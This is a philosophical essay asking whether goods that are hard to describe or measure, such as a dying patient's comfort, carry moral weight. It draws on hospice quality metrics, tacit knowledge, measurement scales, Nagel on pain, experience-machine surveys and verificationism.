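# Do Values That Cannot Be Put into Words or Measured Carry Moral Weight?

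## What does it mean for a value to resist words or numbers?

People value many things they can hardly describe or measure, such as freedom from pain, the company of someone they love and the sense that a place is home. Whether such goods count in a moral decision, and how much, is a question for ethics. The answer also depends on the theory of knowledge, because people often judge these goods without being able to explain their judgement, and on the theory of measurement, because many institutions base their decisions on recorded figures.

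The question arises in hospice care. American hospices report to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people, and CMS's *HQRP Current Measures List* (2026) describes how the agency scores them. One measure is the share of patients whom a registered nurse or medical social worker visited in person on at least two of the last three days of life, regardless of how long the visits lasted. A separate index of ten indicators includes nursing time. A hospice earns one point if its average nursing minutes per day of routine home care are above the tenth percentile, and nothing for minutes beyond that.

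Suppose a hospice must choose between two staffing plans. A nurse has two hours this afternoon, and four patients who will probably die tomorrow have each had one visit, the day before. Under the first plan, she spends half an hour with each patient, and all four will count as visited. Under the second, she may spend the full two hours with one frightened man, and the other three will not count as visited unless somebody sees them tomorrow. Both plans provide the same total minutes, so they score the same on the index, but the first scores better on the visit measure, by four patients to one.

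The first plan may well be better. Three other people get half an hour of company, and a nurse who calls on them can notice pain that needs treatment. But the score does not show which plan is better, because the number of visits is a proxy, a measured quantity used in place of what matters. CMS also surveys relatives after the death and asks, among other things, whether they felt that the hospice team really cared. The official record therefore includes some indirect evidence of what the man gained from those two hours, but it depends on someone else's memory of them.

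### A good that is hard to measure and a judgement that is hard to state

The bedside example involves two difficulties that discussions of the subject often confuse. The first is that the patient's comfort is a good that is hard to measure. The second is that the nurse's judgement is hard to state. As she walks in, she is sure that something is wrong with him, but she cannot tell the doctor what she saw.

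Something can be easy to put into words but hard to measure, or the reverse. "It hurts less when you sit here" is a clear sentence, but it doesn't specify how much less. A nurse may be unable to explain her alarm even though its cause is measurable, such as an infection that a blood test confirms that evening. Evidence that experienced nurses detect trouble they cannot describe would therefore be evidence about their knowledge, not about whether comfort can be measured.

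A large study of human preferences (rankings of one option over another, shown in a choice or stated in an answer) found a similar gap between what people can put into words and what programs can calculate. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism and humour. They compared three ways of predicting which texts people had favoured. The first used only checks that a computer program can carry out, the second added criteria written in ordinary language and applied by a language model, and the third learned directly from the texts and the verdicts. For jokes on Reddit, the written criteria recovered about 85% of what the fullest model could predict of readers' votes. Across the humour tasks, however, programs could reproduce only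 34% of what the criteria captured, the lowest share of any field. People can apparently say what makes a joke work, but they cannot easily turn it into a calculation. The result depends on who reads the criteria, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the word "misdirection" is informative to a reader who already knows many jokes.

### Not yet, and not ever

A value that nobody has stated or measured might still be possible to state or measure. Knowledge is tacit if people have it in practice but have not stated it. It is inarticulable if even a careful speaker could not fully convey it, which is a much stronger condition. A value can resist words, numbers, both, or neither, and there are examples of all four.

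Some things are unsaid only because nobody has yet put them into words. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on his work, recounts that no scientist succeeded with written sources alone. One reason was that a certain wire at the top of the device had to be short. Scientists who copied a working laser copied the short wire without knowing that it mattered, and once somebody understood this, one sentence was enough to explain it. The taste of coffee seems different, because a description can compare it with other tastes, but no description, however long, can give the taste to someone who has never had anything like it.

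The same split applies to numbers. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is based on which minerals scratch which others, so it gives only a ranking. That limit comes from the scratch test rather than from hardness itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, later methods, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, allow far more informative scales, on which one material can be twice as hard as another. A dying patient's religion is different. A hospice can record Catholic as 1 and Buddhist as 2, but the numbers are only names. A better instrument would not turn them into measurements, because which faith a patient holds is not a matter of degree, even if how devout he is may be.

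### Final value and moral weight

Being hard to describe or measure does not make a thing valuable, since an itch, for example, is also hard to describe. The ethical part of the question depends on two further terms.

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, rather than for its usefulness. A morphine pump has none, because people want it for the relief it brings. Most would say that they want the relief for itself. The nurse's company is useful because it calms the patient, but it may also be good in itself. People can test whether they think so by imagining a drug that produces exactly the same calm in an empty room. Anyone who feels that the patient would still have lost something attributes final value to the company.

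Moral weight is how much a consideration counts, relative to others, in deciding what ought to be done. It is not determined by final value, the value something has for its own sake. The pleasure of eating a biscuit is good for its own sake but has very little moral weight. A medicine delivery that keeps forty patients out of pain has a great deal, even though nobody values deliveries for their own sake.

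### Knowing more than one can tell

The best-known account of knowledge that people have but cannot state comes from Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he began with skills. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but cannot say how she does it, and she can ride even if her theory of it is entirely wrong. In a later book, quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell."

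Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person has focal awareness of what she attends to, usually a whole, and subsidiary awareness of the parts she relies on to attend to it. The nurse attends to how her patient is, relying on his colour, the set of his mouth and the rhythm of his breathing. She knows these only through what they contribute to her overall impression. If she turns her full attention to his mouth, she can no longer read it as a sign of his condition. Polanyi compares this to the way a word loses its meaning when a speaker repeats it twenty times and listens to the sound. He also applies the idea to medicine, where a student can learn every symptom from a textbook but still has to learn to recognise the disease at the bedside, under a teacher's guidance.

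We recognise people in the same way. The physicist Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, a man called Gold, and identified him only after seeing a film of him walking. The psychologist Richard Lazarus and a colleague found experimental support for this kind of knowledge. They showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were.

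Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. He denies that this counts against his view, since people could perform the skill before the study without being able to say what they were doing. A learner who has mastered the separate movements must also still find the knack of putting them together. Skills can be taught, but Polanyi argues that every instruction leaves a gap for the pupil to bridge. Teachers ultimately define words for things by pointing at examples, and the pupil has to work out what the examples have in common. Coffee is hard to describe fully for the same reason, because defining it eventually requires giving someone a cup.

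These arguments make a strong case that people can reliably tell things apart using clues they cannot list. But they rely on cases where the judgment can be checked independently. The experimenters knew which syllables brought the shock, and a cyclist who misjudges the balance falls off. The course of the illness may likewise show whether the nurse was right to be alarmed. It is much harder to say what would show whether she was right to be convinced that the frightened man needed her more than the other three did.

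Polanyi's slogan also leaves open whether "cannot tell" means "cannot tell now" or "can never tell". In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins separates three kinds of knowledge that had all been called "tacit" and gives a different answer for each.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken only because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. The nurse may know that her patient always has the radio on and that today it was off, but it has not occurred to her to mention it. A few good questions would bring it out.

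Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle or recognize a weak pulse by touch. Collins holds that this too can in principle become explicit. Polanyi gave a formula for cycling, in which the rider corrects a lean of angle α at speed v by steering a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by applying this formula, but a robot with faster reactions might.

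Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but how irregular a loaf can be and still be acceptable depends on the people who make and eat bread. At a deathbed, this knowledge might be knowing when silence is companionable and when it is neglectful, which differs from family to family. Collins thinks nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he allows that a future science of society might prove him wrong.

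The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, so the nurse cannot tell from her feeling of certainty whether she forgot to mention a fact or knows something that no report could convey. Research on preferences offers some indirect support for the collective kind. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria tended to miss more of people's preferences when more people took part in each judgement (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks), and that crowd votes were harder to capture in words than the choices of editors and juries. They do not call the missing part tacit knowledge, because they have only ruled out some other explanations.

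*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins has classified tasks when he meant to classify knowledge. On his account, a person's ability to cycle becomes less tacit once somebody shows that a robot could do it by formula, even though nothing about the person has changed. The essay also doubts that the short wire was ever an example of knowledge, because the scientists were copying a design, not responding to the wire's length. Both points seem right. In the hospice case, they suggest asking first whether the nurse is responding to anything at all or merely following a habit that happens to work, and then, as separate questions, whether she can state what she responds to and whether anyone could.

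### What a number on a scale carries

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years its 19 members still disagreed. One maintained that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement does not always require addition. It comes in several forms, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave the information intact.

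An ordinal scale records only order. If a nurse ranks four patients by distress, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and the numbers 1, 2, 3, 50 record the same facts. An interval scale also records the size of differences. In Celsius, for example, the step from 20 to 30 degrees equals the step from 50 to 60. But the zero on an interval scale is a convention, so ratios between its values are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so "twice as much" remains true in any unit. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero, and on it the hotter object is only about 10% hotter.

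| Scale | What the numbers carry | Permitted change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keeps the order | Mohs hardness, rankings |
| Interval | Order and differences | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | x′ = ax, with a positive | Kelvin, length, duration |

A good is measurable here if it has a place on one of these scales. Mistaking one scale for another can reverse a decision. Suppose nurses record comfort as poor, fair or good, and code the answers 1, 2 and 3. One staffing plan leaves two patients at fair, and another leaves one at poor and one at good, so both average 2. The codes 1, 2 and 5 preserve the order equally well, but with them the second plan has the higher average, 3 to 2. With 1, 4 and 5, the first plan has the higher average, 4 to 3, although the patients' comfort is the same in each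 case.

Questionnaires constantly raise this doubt. In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out that we do not know whether "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as "agree" is from "neutral". The steps may still be equal. Stevens thought that, strictly, researchers should not average ordinal data, but he saw that doing so often led to fruitful results and did not want to outlaw it. He also thought that sensation could be measured. Listeners had judged how many times louder one tone was than another, and he classed the resulting loudness scale as a ratio scale. Whether pain or grief can be measured in a similar way depends on the evidence about measures of feeling.

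CMS avoids the averaging problem in its family survey. Relatives rate the hospice from 0 to 10, and CMS publishes the percentage who answered 9 or 10, which depends only on the order of the answers. However, a hospice that raises a family's rating from 2 to 8 does not improve its published figure.

Even this cautious method assumes that one daughter's 9 means what another's does. A scale that works for one person does not by itself allow comparisons between people. Two thermometers with unfamiliar markings illustrate why. Each shows whether its own room has warmed up, and by how much more than yesterday, but a reading of 40 on one and 20 on the other doesn't show which room is hotter. Comparing the rises requires a shared unit, and comparing the temperatures also requires a shared zero. The freezing and boiling points of water supply both for thermometers, but there is no agreed equivalent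 for people. CMS adjusts its scores for how relatives took the survey and for differences in the mix of patients and families. This removes some distortions but does not show that any two relatives use the numbers the same way.

The hospice cannot avoid such comparisons, because it is weighing two hours for one man against half an hour each for three other people. It may face a further difficulty if company and pain relief are incommensurable, meaning that no single unit can express both.

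### Existence, weight and amount

Someone who defends the two-hour visit could be claiming that the good exists, meaning that the man gained something from the nurse's company that the visit count doesn't capture. They might also claim that this good has moral weight, so that a manager who ignored it would be overlooking a reason relevant to what she ought to do. The most ambitious claim is that somebody can know how much weight it has, at least well enough to say whether it outweighs the visits that the other three patients missed.

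The manager might accept that the company did the man good but deny that this gives the hospice any reason to provide it. Or she might agree that it does but have no idea how that reason compares with the reasons for three half-hour visits. She still has to fill in the rota, and whichever plan she chooses commits her to a rough view of how they compare.

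## Do feelings and experience matter in themselves?

Almost everyone agrees that pain is bad for the person who has it. In *The View from Nowhere*, Thomas Nagel (1986) argued that it also gives other people reasons to act. If he is right and the hospice manager admits that the frightened man is suffering, she must also accept that his suffering bears on what she ought to do.

### The argument from pain

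The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person in pain has a reason to end it.
2. The reason lies in the pain itself, whatever the pain leads to.
3. Other people can share this reason, because what makes the pain bad does not depend on whose pain it is.
4. So pain is bad for its own sake, and everyone has some reason to prevent or relieve it.

Grief challenges the claim that pain always gives its sufferer a reason to end it. On the day of the funeral, a widow might refuse a pill that would end her grief. She might refuse it because grief seems to her the right response to what has happened, not because she expects it to be useful. Hookom, in *But What Kind of Badness?*, uses grief to argue that pain as such may be bad although some particular pains are not. A defender of Nagel can answer that the widow has a reason to take the pill and a stronger reason to refuse it. But that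 answer assumes that the hurt can be separated from the rest of the grief, which is doubtful. Nagel's premise is much safer for bodily pain, such as a burn or a kidney stone, which is the kind he relied on.

Philosophers disagree even about why bodily pain gives us a reason to end it. Some say the reason is how the pain feels, while others say it is the sufferer's dislike of the feeling. The two nearly always occur together, but people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows a brain injury, report that they feel pain and do not mind it. If they are right about what they feel, the sensation alone may give no reason to end it.

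The second premise is easier to defend. Pain often has useful effects, such as making people let go of hot pans, and harmful ones, such as lost sleep. To set these aside, imagine a patient who can choose between two drugs for an operation. Both keep him still and leave him with no memory of the operation, and neither does him lasting harm, but only one stops the pain. He has a good reason to choose that one, even though the pain would have no later effects.

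Most of the controversy is about whether one person's pain gives other people a reason to want it relieved. In *The limits of objectivity*, Nagel imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his neighbour's pain gives the neighbour one. When the man asks why his neighbour's pain should give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller, Nagel replies that "this question is crazy."

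The reply relies on a distinction between two kinds of reason. An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it, as when a father has a reason to help his own child. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone. Nagel thought that pain gives agent-neutral reasons because, at the most basic level, seeing how bad a pain is does not involve the idea that it is *mine*. The sufferer's judgement is "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

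Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objected that Nagel had not justified this step. Everyone's pain may be equally awful, but that makes it bad for all of us only if the awfulness is agent-neutral. Every player in a chess tournament has a reason to want to win, but this gives spectators no reason to want each player to win. Nagel has to show that pain is different, and his evidence is his description of how pain seems to the person who has it. Hookom finds that description implausible, and a man with a kidney stone may indeed be thinking only of himself.

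Carlson is right that there is a gap. But anyone who refuses to cross it ends up close to ethical egoism, which implies that a person's suffering is in itself no reason for someone else not to torture him. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, calls egoism "a wicked doctrine that is wickedly hard to refute." Most people are more confident that torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim than they are of any argument a sceptic could make against it, and that is a fair reason to accept the premise without a proof.

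In reply to Nagel, Christine Korsgaard argued that values are neither subjective nor objective but intersubjective, arising from relations between people. On this account, a neighbour's pain gives someone a reason to help because of the relation between them, and we don't have to show that pain is bad independently of anyone's point of view. Both Korsgaard's account and Nagel's give a nurse a reason to relieve a patient's pain.

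The argument shows that the man's pain has moral weight, but not how much. It also doesn't show that everything else he cares about counts in the same way. Nagel held that many reasons come from a person's own projects, so a patient's ambition to finish his memoirs may give him a strong reason to act without giving a stranger any reason to help.

### One life under three theories

Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being, or what makes a life good for the person living it, into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. They have different implications for how good the following life is. A woman in the room next to the frightened man's has a son who broke off contact ten years ago. For the past year she has received a weekly letter in his name, and she is happy because she believes he has forgiven her. But her sister writes the letters, and the woman will die without finding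 out.

A hedonist holds that only pleasure is good for a person for its own sake, and only pain or other unpleasant experience is bad. Sprigge (2000), in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, treats pleasurableness as a quality of experiences themselves. For a hedonist, the letters made the woman's last year better, and the deception does not harm her because it never causes her distress.

A desire theorist holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The woman wanted her son's forgiveness, not just the belief that she had it, so her life lacks what she most wanted even though she will never notice. If she had wanted only to feel forgiven, the letters would have given her that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that for people who desire only mental states, a desire theory gives the same results as a theory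 on which only mental states matter.

An objective-list theorist holds that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure. On this view, the woman's happiness makes her life better, while her false belief and her son's absence make it worse. Her sister's devotion may also make it better, although she does not know of it. Even if she had said she would rather not know the truth, the theorist would regard her ignorance as a loss.

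Each verdict is hard to accept in some way. The hedonist has to say that whether the woman's son forgave her makes no difference to how well her life went. The desire theorist has to explain how getting what one wants can be good for someone who never learns that she got it. The objective-list theorist has to justify the list and explain how something can be good for a person who is indifferent to it. All three theories give weight to experience, since pleasure is on nearly every objective list and nearly everyone wants to be free of pain, but they disagree about whether anything else counts.

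### The experience machine

The best-known argument that something besides experience counts comes from Robert Nozick. In the version he published in 1989, he asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem, or loving someone and being loved in return. Once inside, they would forget that they had entered. Everyone else could use a machine too, so nobody would need to stay out to help others. Nozick asked whether readers would plug in for the rest of their lives.

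If only experience matters to how well a life goes, nearly everyone would be better off inside the experience machine. Most readers refuse to enter, apparently because they want to live in contact with reality. Their refusal does not prove that such contact is valuable, since many people can value the wrong things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which many people care about reality for its own sake because it has final value. Dan Weijers, a critic of the argument, listed 28 philosophers who treated it as a refutation of hedonism.

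The inference fails if something else explains the refusals better, and several philosophers have tested this by changing the story. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) reversed it by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life so far in a machine, and to say whether they wanted to unplug. He told one group nothing about their real life, a second that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the percentages.

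Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original story to one group of first-year students and new versions to others. In one new version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. The students judged which life would be best for Boris from then on. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked adults in the United States what would be best for themselves, and told some of them that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

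| Survey | Choice | Participants | Favoured reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original offer | 79 students | 84% |
| De Brigard | Unplug to an unspecified life | 24 students | 54% |
| De Brigard | Unplug to prison | 24 students | 13% |
| De Brigard | Unplug to wealth in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 students | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 people online | 90% |
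| Weijers | Own choice | 140 people online | 58% |
| Weijers | Own choice, family and friends in machines | 101 people online | 32% |

(Rowland gives the size of the first Boris survey as 82, but Weijers's own notes give 77, which also fits the percentage better.)

De Brigard attributes these choices to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People who think they are in reality want to stay there, and many of those who imagine they are already in a machine want to stay in the machine. But his figures are weak evidence for this. With 24 students in each group, the difference between the unspecified life and Monaco is one student. The prison result may show only that people dislike prison. And as Rowland observes, the reversed story does not remove the bias, because it makes the machine the status quo.

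The Boris story is better designed, because Boris has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. The share who favoured the machine was 40 percentage points higher than for Nozick's original offer. According to Weijers's later slides, removing distractions from the story added 16 points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and splitting Boris's life between the two added another 12. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's offer had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break. In another survey, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or embellished the story, compared with 39% of other people.

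These results seriously weaken the argument as a refutation of hedonism. When the machine offers Boris far more enjoyment, a small majority thinks he should take it. But they may still think reality has some value. Rowland suggests that many people value both reality and pleasure but give pleasure more weight, which would explain why nine in ten chose reality for Boris when he would be equally happy either way.

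*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) discusses a weakness in Rowland's result. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life for Boris, since he gives up nothing for it and it might be worth something. Rowland also gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. The survey therefore shows that few people are certain that reality is worthless, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

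The 2018 surveys suggest that much of the attraction of reality lies in particular people. In both versions, the machine supplies improved copies of the user's favourite people. Most respondents stayed out of the machine while their real families were outside, but only a third did so once their families had gone. This does not help the hedonist, for whom a convincing copy of a daughter would be as good as the daughter. The hedonist could reply that respondents were thinking of their duties to their families. Weijers had told them to ignore these duties, but some people find that hard. In the survey of philosophers, one respondent explained choosing reality by saying that a girlfriend would be sad.

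A similar thought experiment imagines a drug that produces the same calm as the nurse's company, in an empty room. It is closer to a variant in which a pill brings wonderful feelings but leaves the user's perception of the world intact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 53% of people accepted the pill, compared with 29% for the machine. Since answers shift this much with the details, it makes sense to ask the question in both directions. If the patient were already calm on the drug, would he gain anything from a nurse's company that left him feeling exactly the same without it? Someone who thinks the company is better in both versions has firmer grounds for attributing final value to it.

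### Why experience resists description

Feelings would still be hard to describe if we had more words for them. In a 1974 essay, Nagel proposed that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. He used the example of bats, which find their way by echo. A zoologist can learn how a bat's calls work, what its brain does with the echoes and where it will fly next without knowing what it is like to perceive a moth this way. Nagel traced the difficulty to objective description itself, which leaves out particular points of view. Science, for example, describes heat in terms of moving molecules and leaves out how warmth feels to us. Because an experience exists only from somebody's point of view, an objective description will miss it.

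Frank Jackson made a related argument about human experience in 1982. He imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, though he later changed his mind. Other philosophers replied that Mary learns no new fact but gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. If so, what she gains resembles the cyclist's skill in Polanyi's example. On either account, she gains something she could not have got from her books.

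The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a woman who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for her, and that the experience may also change what she cares about. She therefore cannot decide in the usual way, by imagining each future and judging which she would prefer. Asking parents, or looking up how satisfied they are on average, would not tell her what it will be like for her. Paul suggests that she can still choose based on whether she wants to find out.

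As the example of the itch showed, being hard to describe does not make a feeling valuable. Nor does it always hide the value, because people can know that an experience is good or bad without knowing what it is like. A few people have never been able to feel pain. A doctor with this condition could see that patients in pain beg for it to stop, and she would know that she ought to give them morphine, though she might misjudge how badly they needed it. Similarly, if the hospice manager has never been close to death, she knows that the man's fear is bad but may be wrong about how bad.

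### Whether consciousness itself has value

Kriegel argues in *The Value of Consciousness* that separate debates about well-being, animals and medicine share a question about what consciousness is worth. Andrew Lee distinguishes two answers in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?* (2018). On the positive view, being conscious is valuable in itself, whatever the experience is like. On the neutral view, which Lee prefers, consciousness itself is neither good nor bad, and experiences such as relief and agony are good or bad because of what they are like.

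The difference could matter to a family deciding whether to keep a relative on a ventilator. Suppose all he will ever experience is a faint, steady grey, neither pleasant nor unpleasant. On the positive view, his experience gives the family some reason to continue, but on the neutral view it gives them none. The positive view also implies that even agony is good in one respect, because it is a conscious state. Its defenders can say that the badness far outweighs this good, but it is hard to see what the good is. Joshua Shepherd likewise emphasises what an experience contains, including its emotions, how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its overall shape.

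Kriegel raises a harder problem using zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. Most people feel that nothing could be good or bad for a zombie. This fits the positive view, but the neutral view explains it just as well, since a being without experiences has no good or bad ones.

The intuition is more awkward for anyone who thinks that things besides experience also make a life go well. A zombie could write a great novel, and if it can want things at all, it could get what it wants. Desire theorists and objective-list theorists have to explain why neither would do it any good. In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, Kriegel (2022) considers five explanations of the intuition and the option of rejecting it, and finds considerable drawbacks in each. The zombie and the experience machine both fit the view that nothing can be good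 for a being without experience, but that things besides experience also count for beings that have it.

### The challenge from illusionism

All of this assumes that experiences have the felt qualities they seem to have. Illusionists, such as Keith Frankish, deny this. They accept that people in pain wince, can think of nothing else and beg for relief, and that pain seems to have a private quality that words cannot capture. But they hold that this quality doesn't exist and only seems to because the brain misrepresents its own activity.

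Some situations seem good or bad because of the conscious experiences in them. Kammerer argues in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* that if those experiences lack the qualities people attribute to them, it is unclear what makes torture bad for its victim.

Anyone who is surer that pain is bad because of how it feels than of any theory of the brain can reasonably reject illusionism. An illusionist can instead say that pain is bad because of the reactions that make it up, such as the sufferer's desperate wish for it to stop. People who already think pain is bad because the sufferer dislikes it could accept this with little change to their view. On this view, the burned man in Nagel's example would still have a reason to take a painkiller, and his neighbour would still have a reason to want him to have it.

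The illusionist then has to say which reactions matter. During an operation, a patient's heart may race and his muscles may pull away from the scalpel even though he is fully unconscious. Most people would say this is not bad for him, because he feels nothing. The illusionist needs to identify what the patient's reactions lack and explain why its presence makes pain bad.

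## Must something be measurable to count morally?

The argument from pain takes for granted that one person can know that another is suffering, and that it is true to call the suffering bad. In the first half of the twentieth century, several scientists and philosophers came to doubt one or both of these things. Their doubts support an argument against giving any weight to goods that nobody can measure:

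1. If no possible observation would count for or against a claim, the claim states no fact.
2. Claims about goods that nobody can measure are of this kind.
3. Only factual claims should guide decisions that affect other people.
4. So claims about unmeasurable goods should not guide such decisions.

Suppose a colleague tells the hospice manager that the nurse's company gave the frightened man something valuable, but that it would never show in anything he said or did, or on any instrument. Another colleague denies it. Whatever happens next will fit both opinions. The sceptic thinks that the two are not really disagreeing about the man, and that a manager who took a nurse away from three other patients on such grounds could not justify the decision to their families. The sceptic objects only to goods that no instrument or observer could ever detect, not to those that a better instrument might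 one day reveal.

### From physics to economics

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means only the operations people use to apply it, a view known as operationalism. Physicists had long talked of distant events happening "at the same time" without saying how to establish this, until Einstein showed that observers moving at different speeds get different answers. Bridgman wanted to prevent another such surprise. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are strictly two concepts, even if the results agree. Likewise, "comfort" would mean one thing in a family survey and another in a nurse's notes, and it would mean nothing if there were no procedure for applying it.

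The British philosopher A. J. Ayer defended a related view, verificationism, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that, apart from truths of logic and mathematics, a sentence has factual meaning only if some possible observation bears on whether it is true. He concluded that moral judgements have no factual meaning. On his theory of moral language, emotivism, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the other person stole it. The rest of the sentence expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would.

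Emotivism gives the sceptic less help than it seems to, because it applies to every value judgement, whether or not the good can be measured. With a perfect pain meter, we could verify that the man's pain had fallen by half, but not that this was good. "It is better to visit four patients than one" also fails Ayer's test, although anyone can count visits. An emotivist who refused to act on unverifiable values would also have to ignore the measurable ones.

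Behaviourists applied a similar standard to the mind. In 1913 the psychologist John B. Watson urged his colleagues to give up introspection and study only behaviour. As a rule for research, this left open whether people have feelings they do not show. Some philosophers later went further and held that being in pain is just wincing and groaning, or being disposed to do so. Paralysis is a problem for this view. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith and his colleagues reported an experiment in which he took enough of a curare drug, which paralyses the muscles, that he could not move or breathe unaided. He took no anaesthetic, and he said afterwards that he had been awake and able to feel throughout. A behaviourist can reply that he would have reacted if he could, but the natural explanation for that is that he felt something.

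In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins doubted that one person's satisfaction can be measured against another's. Many economists had argued that an extra pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that an observer can learn what each man prefers by watching what he chooses. But he argued that the observer cannot tell from these choices whose satisfaction is greater, and that neither man can find out by examining his own mind. The two men's satisfactions have no shared unit. Robbins concluded that economists had been presenting a value judgement as science.

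Robbins did not conclude that people should stop comparing satisfactions. In 1938 he wrote that he was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, provided nobody claimed to have established this scientifically. Many economists, however, relied instead on the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. That criterion cannot rank the hospice's two staffing plans, because each gives somebody less time with the nurse than the other would. Modern measures of happiness may offer a partial answer to Robbins.

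### Evidence without numbers

Ayer's test does not meet its own standard. No observation bears on the claim that only observable differences give a sentence factual meaning, and the claim is not a truth of logic either. Ayer could instead offer it as a rule for using the word "meaningful", but a defender of unmeasured goods could then decline to adopt it.

The test also proved hard to state. In 1936 Ayer counted a sentence as factual if, combined with other premises, it implied an observation that did not follow from those premises alone. He later saw that any sentence meets this definition. "The Absolute is lazy" and "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together imply "This is white", which does not follow from the second sentence alone, so "The Absolute is lazy" counts as factual. Ayer revised the definition in 1946, but three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that almost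 any sentence met the revised version too.

Still, the idea behind the test is sensible. If a claim does not affect what anyone should expect to see, hear or feel, it is hard to find a reason to believe it. The sceptic can therefore drop the theory of meaning and say only that claims about unmeasurable goods lack evidence.

We can have evidence of something without being able to measure it. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and this doesn't require a scale. If a patient stops gripping the bed rail, asks the nurse to stay and falls asleep while she is there, the nurse's manager has evidence that her company helped him, even without a way to measure how much. Juries also convict people without measuring guilt on a scale. A number can even be recorded without evidence, as when someone facing a deadline enters a 7 for the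 "spiritual wellbeing" of a patient they have never met.

People need this unmeasured kind of evidence even to build a measure. Everyone accepts that the family survey could be wrong about comfort, so comfort can't simply be whatever the survey records. If the relatives of patients who died in agony regularly gave top marks for pain relief, CMS would suspect the survey, and it could do so only because its staff already had some idea of what pain relief is.

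That prior idea may be rough and partly mistaken. The first makers of thermometers relied on their sense of hot and cold to tell that the liquid rose as things got warmer. Their instruments later showed that this sense can mislead, since the same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. Measures of feeling may correct people's impressions in the same way, so they are worth developing. But if an early thermometer had given boiling water a lower reading than ice, its maker would have blamed the thermometer.

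The sceptic's remaining premise is that only factual claims should guide decisions that affect other people. This is a claim about what people should do, so by Ayer's standard it is not factual. Facts alone also do not settle decisions. The manager may know exactly how many counted visits each plan would produce and still have to decide whether counted visits matter. If she leaves out the man's comfort because she has no figure for it, she is in effect valuing it at zero, without evidence that zero is correct.

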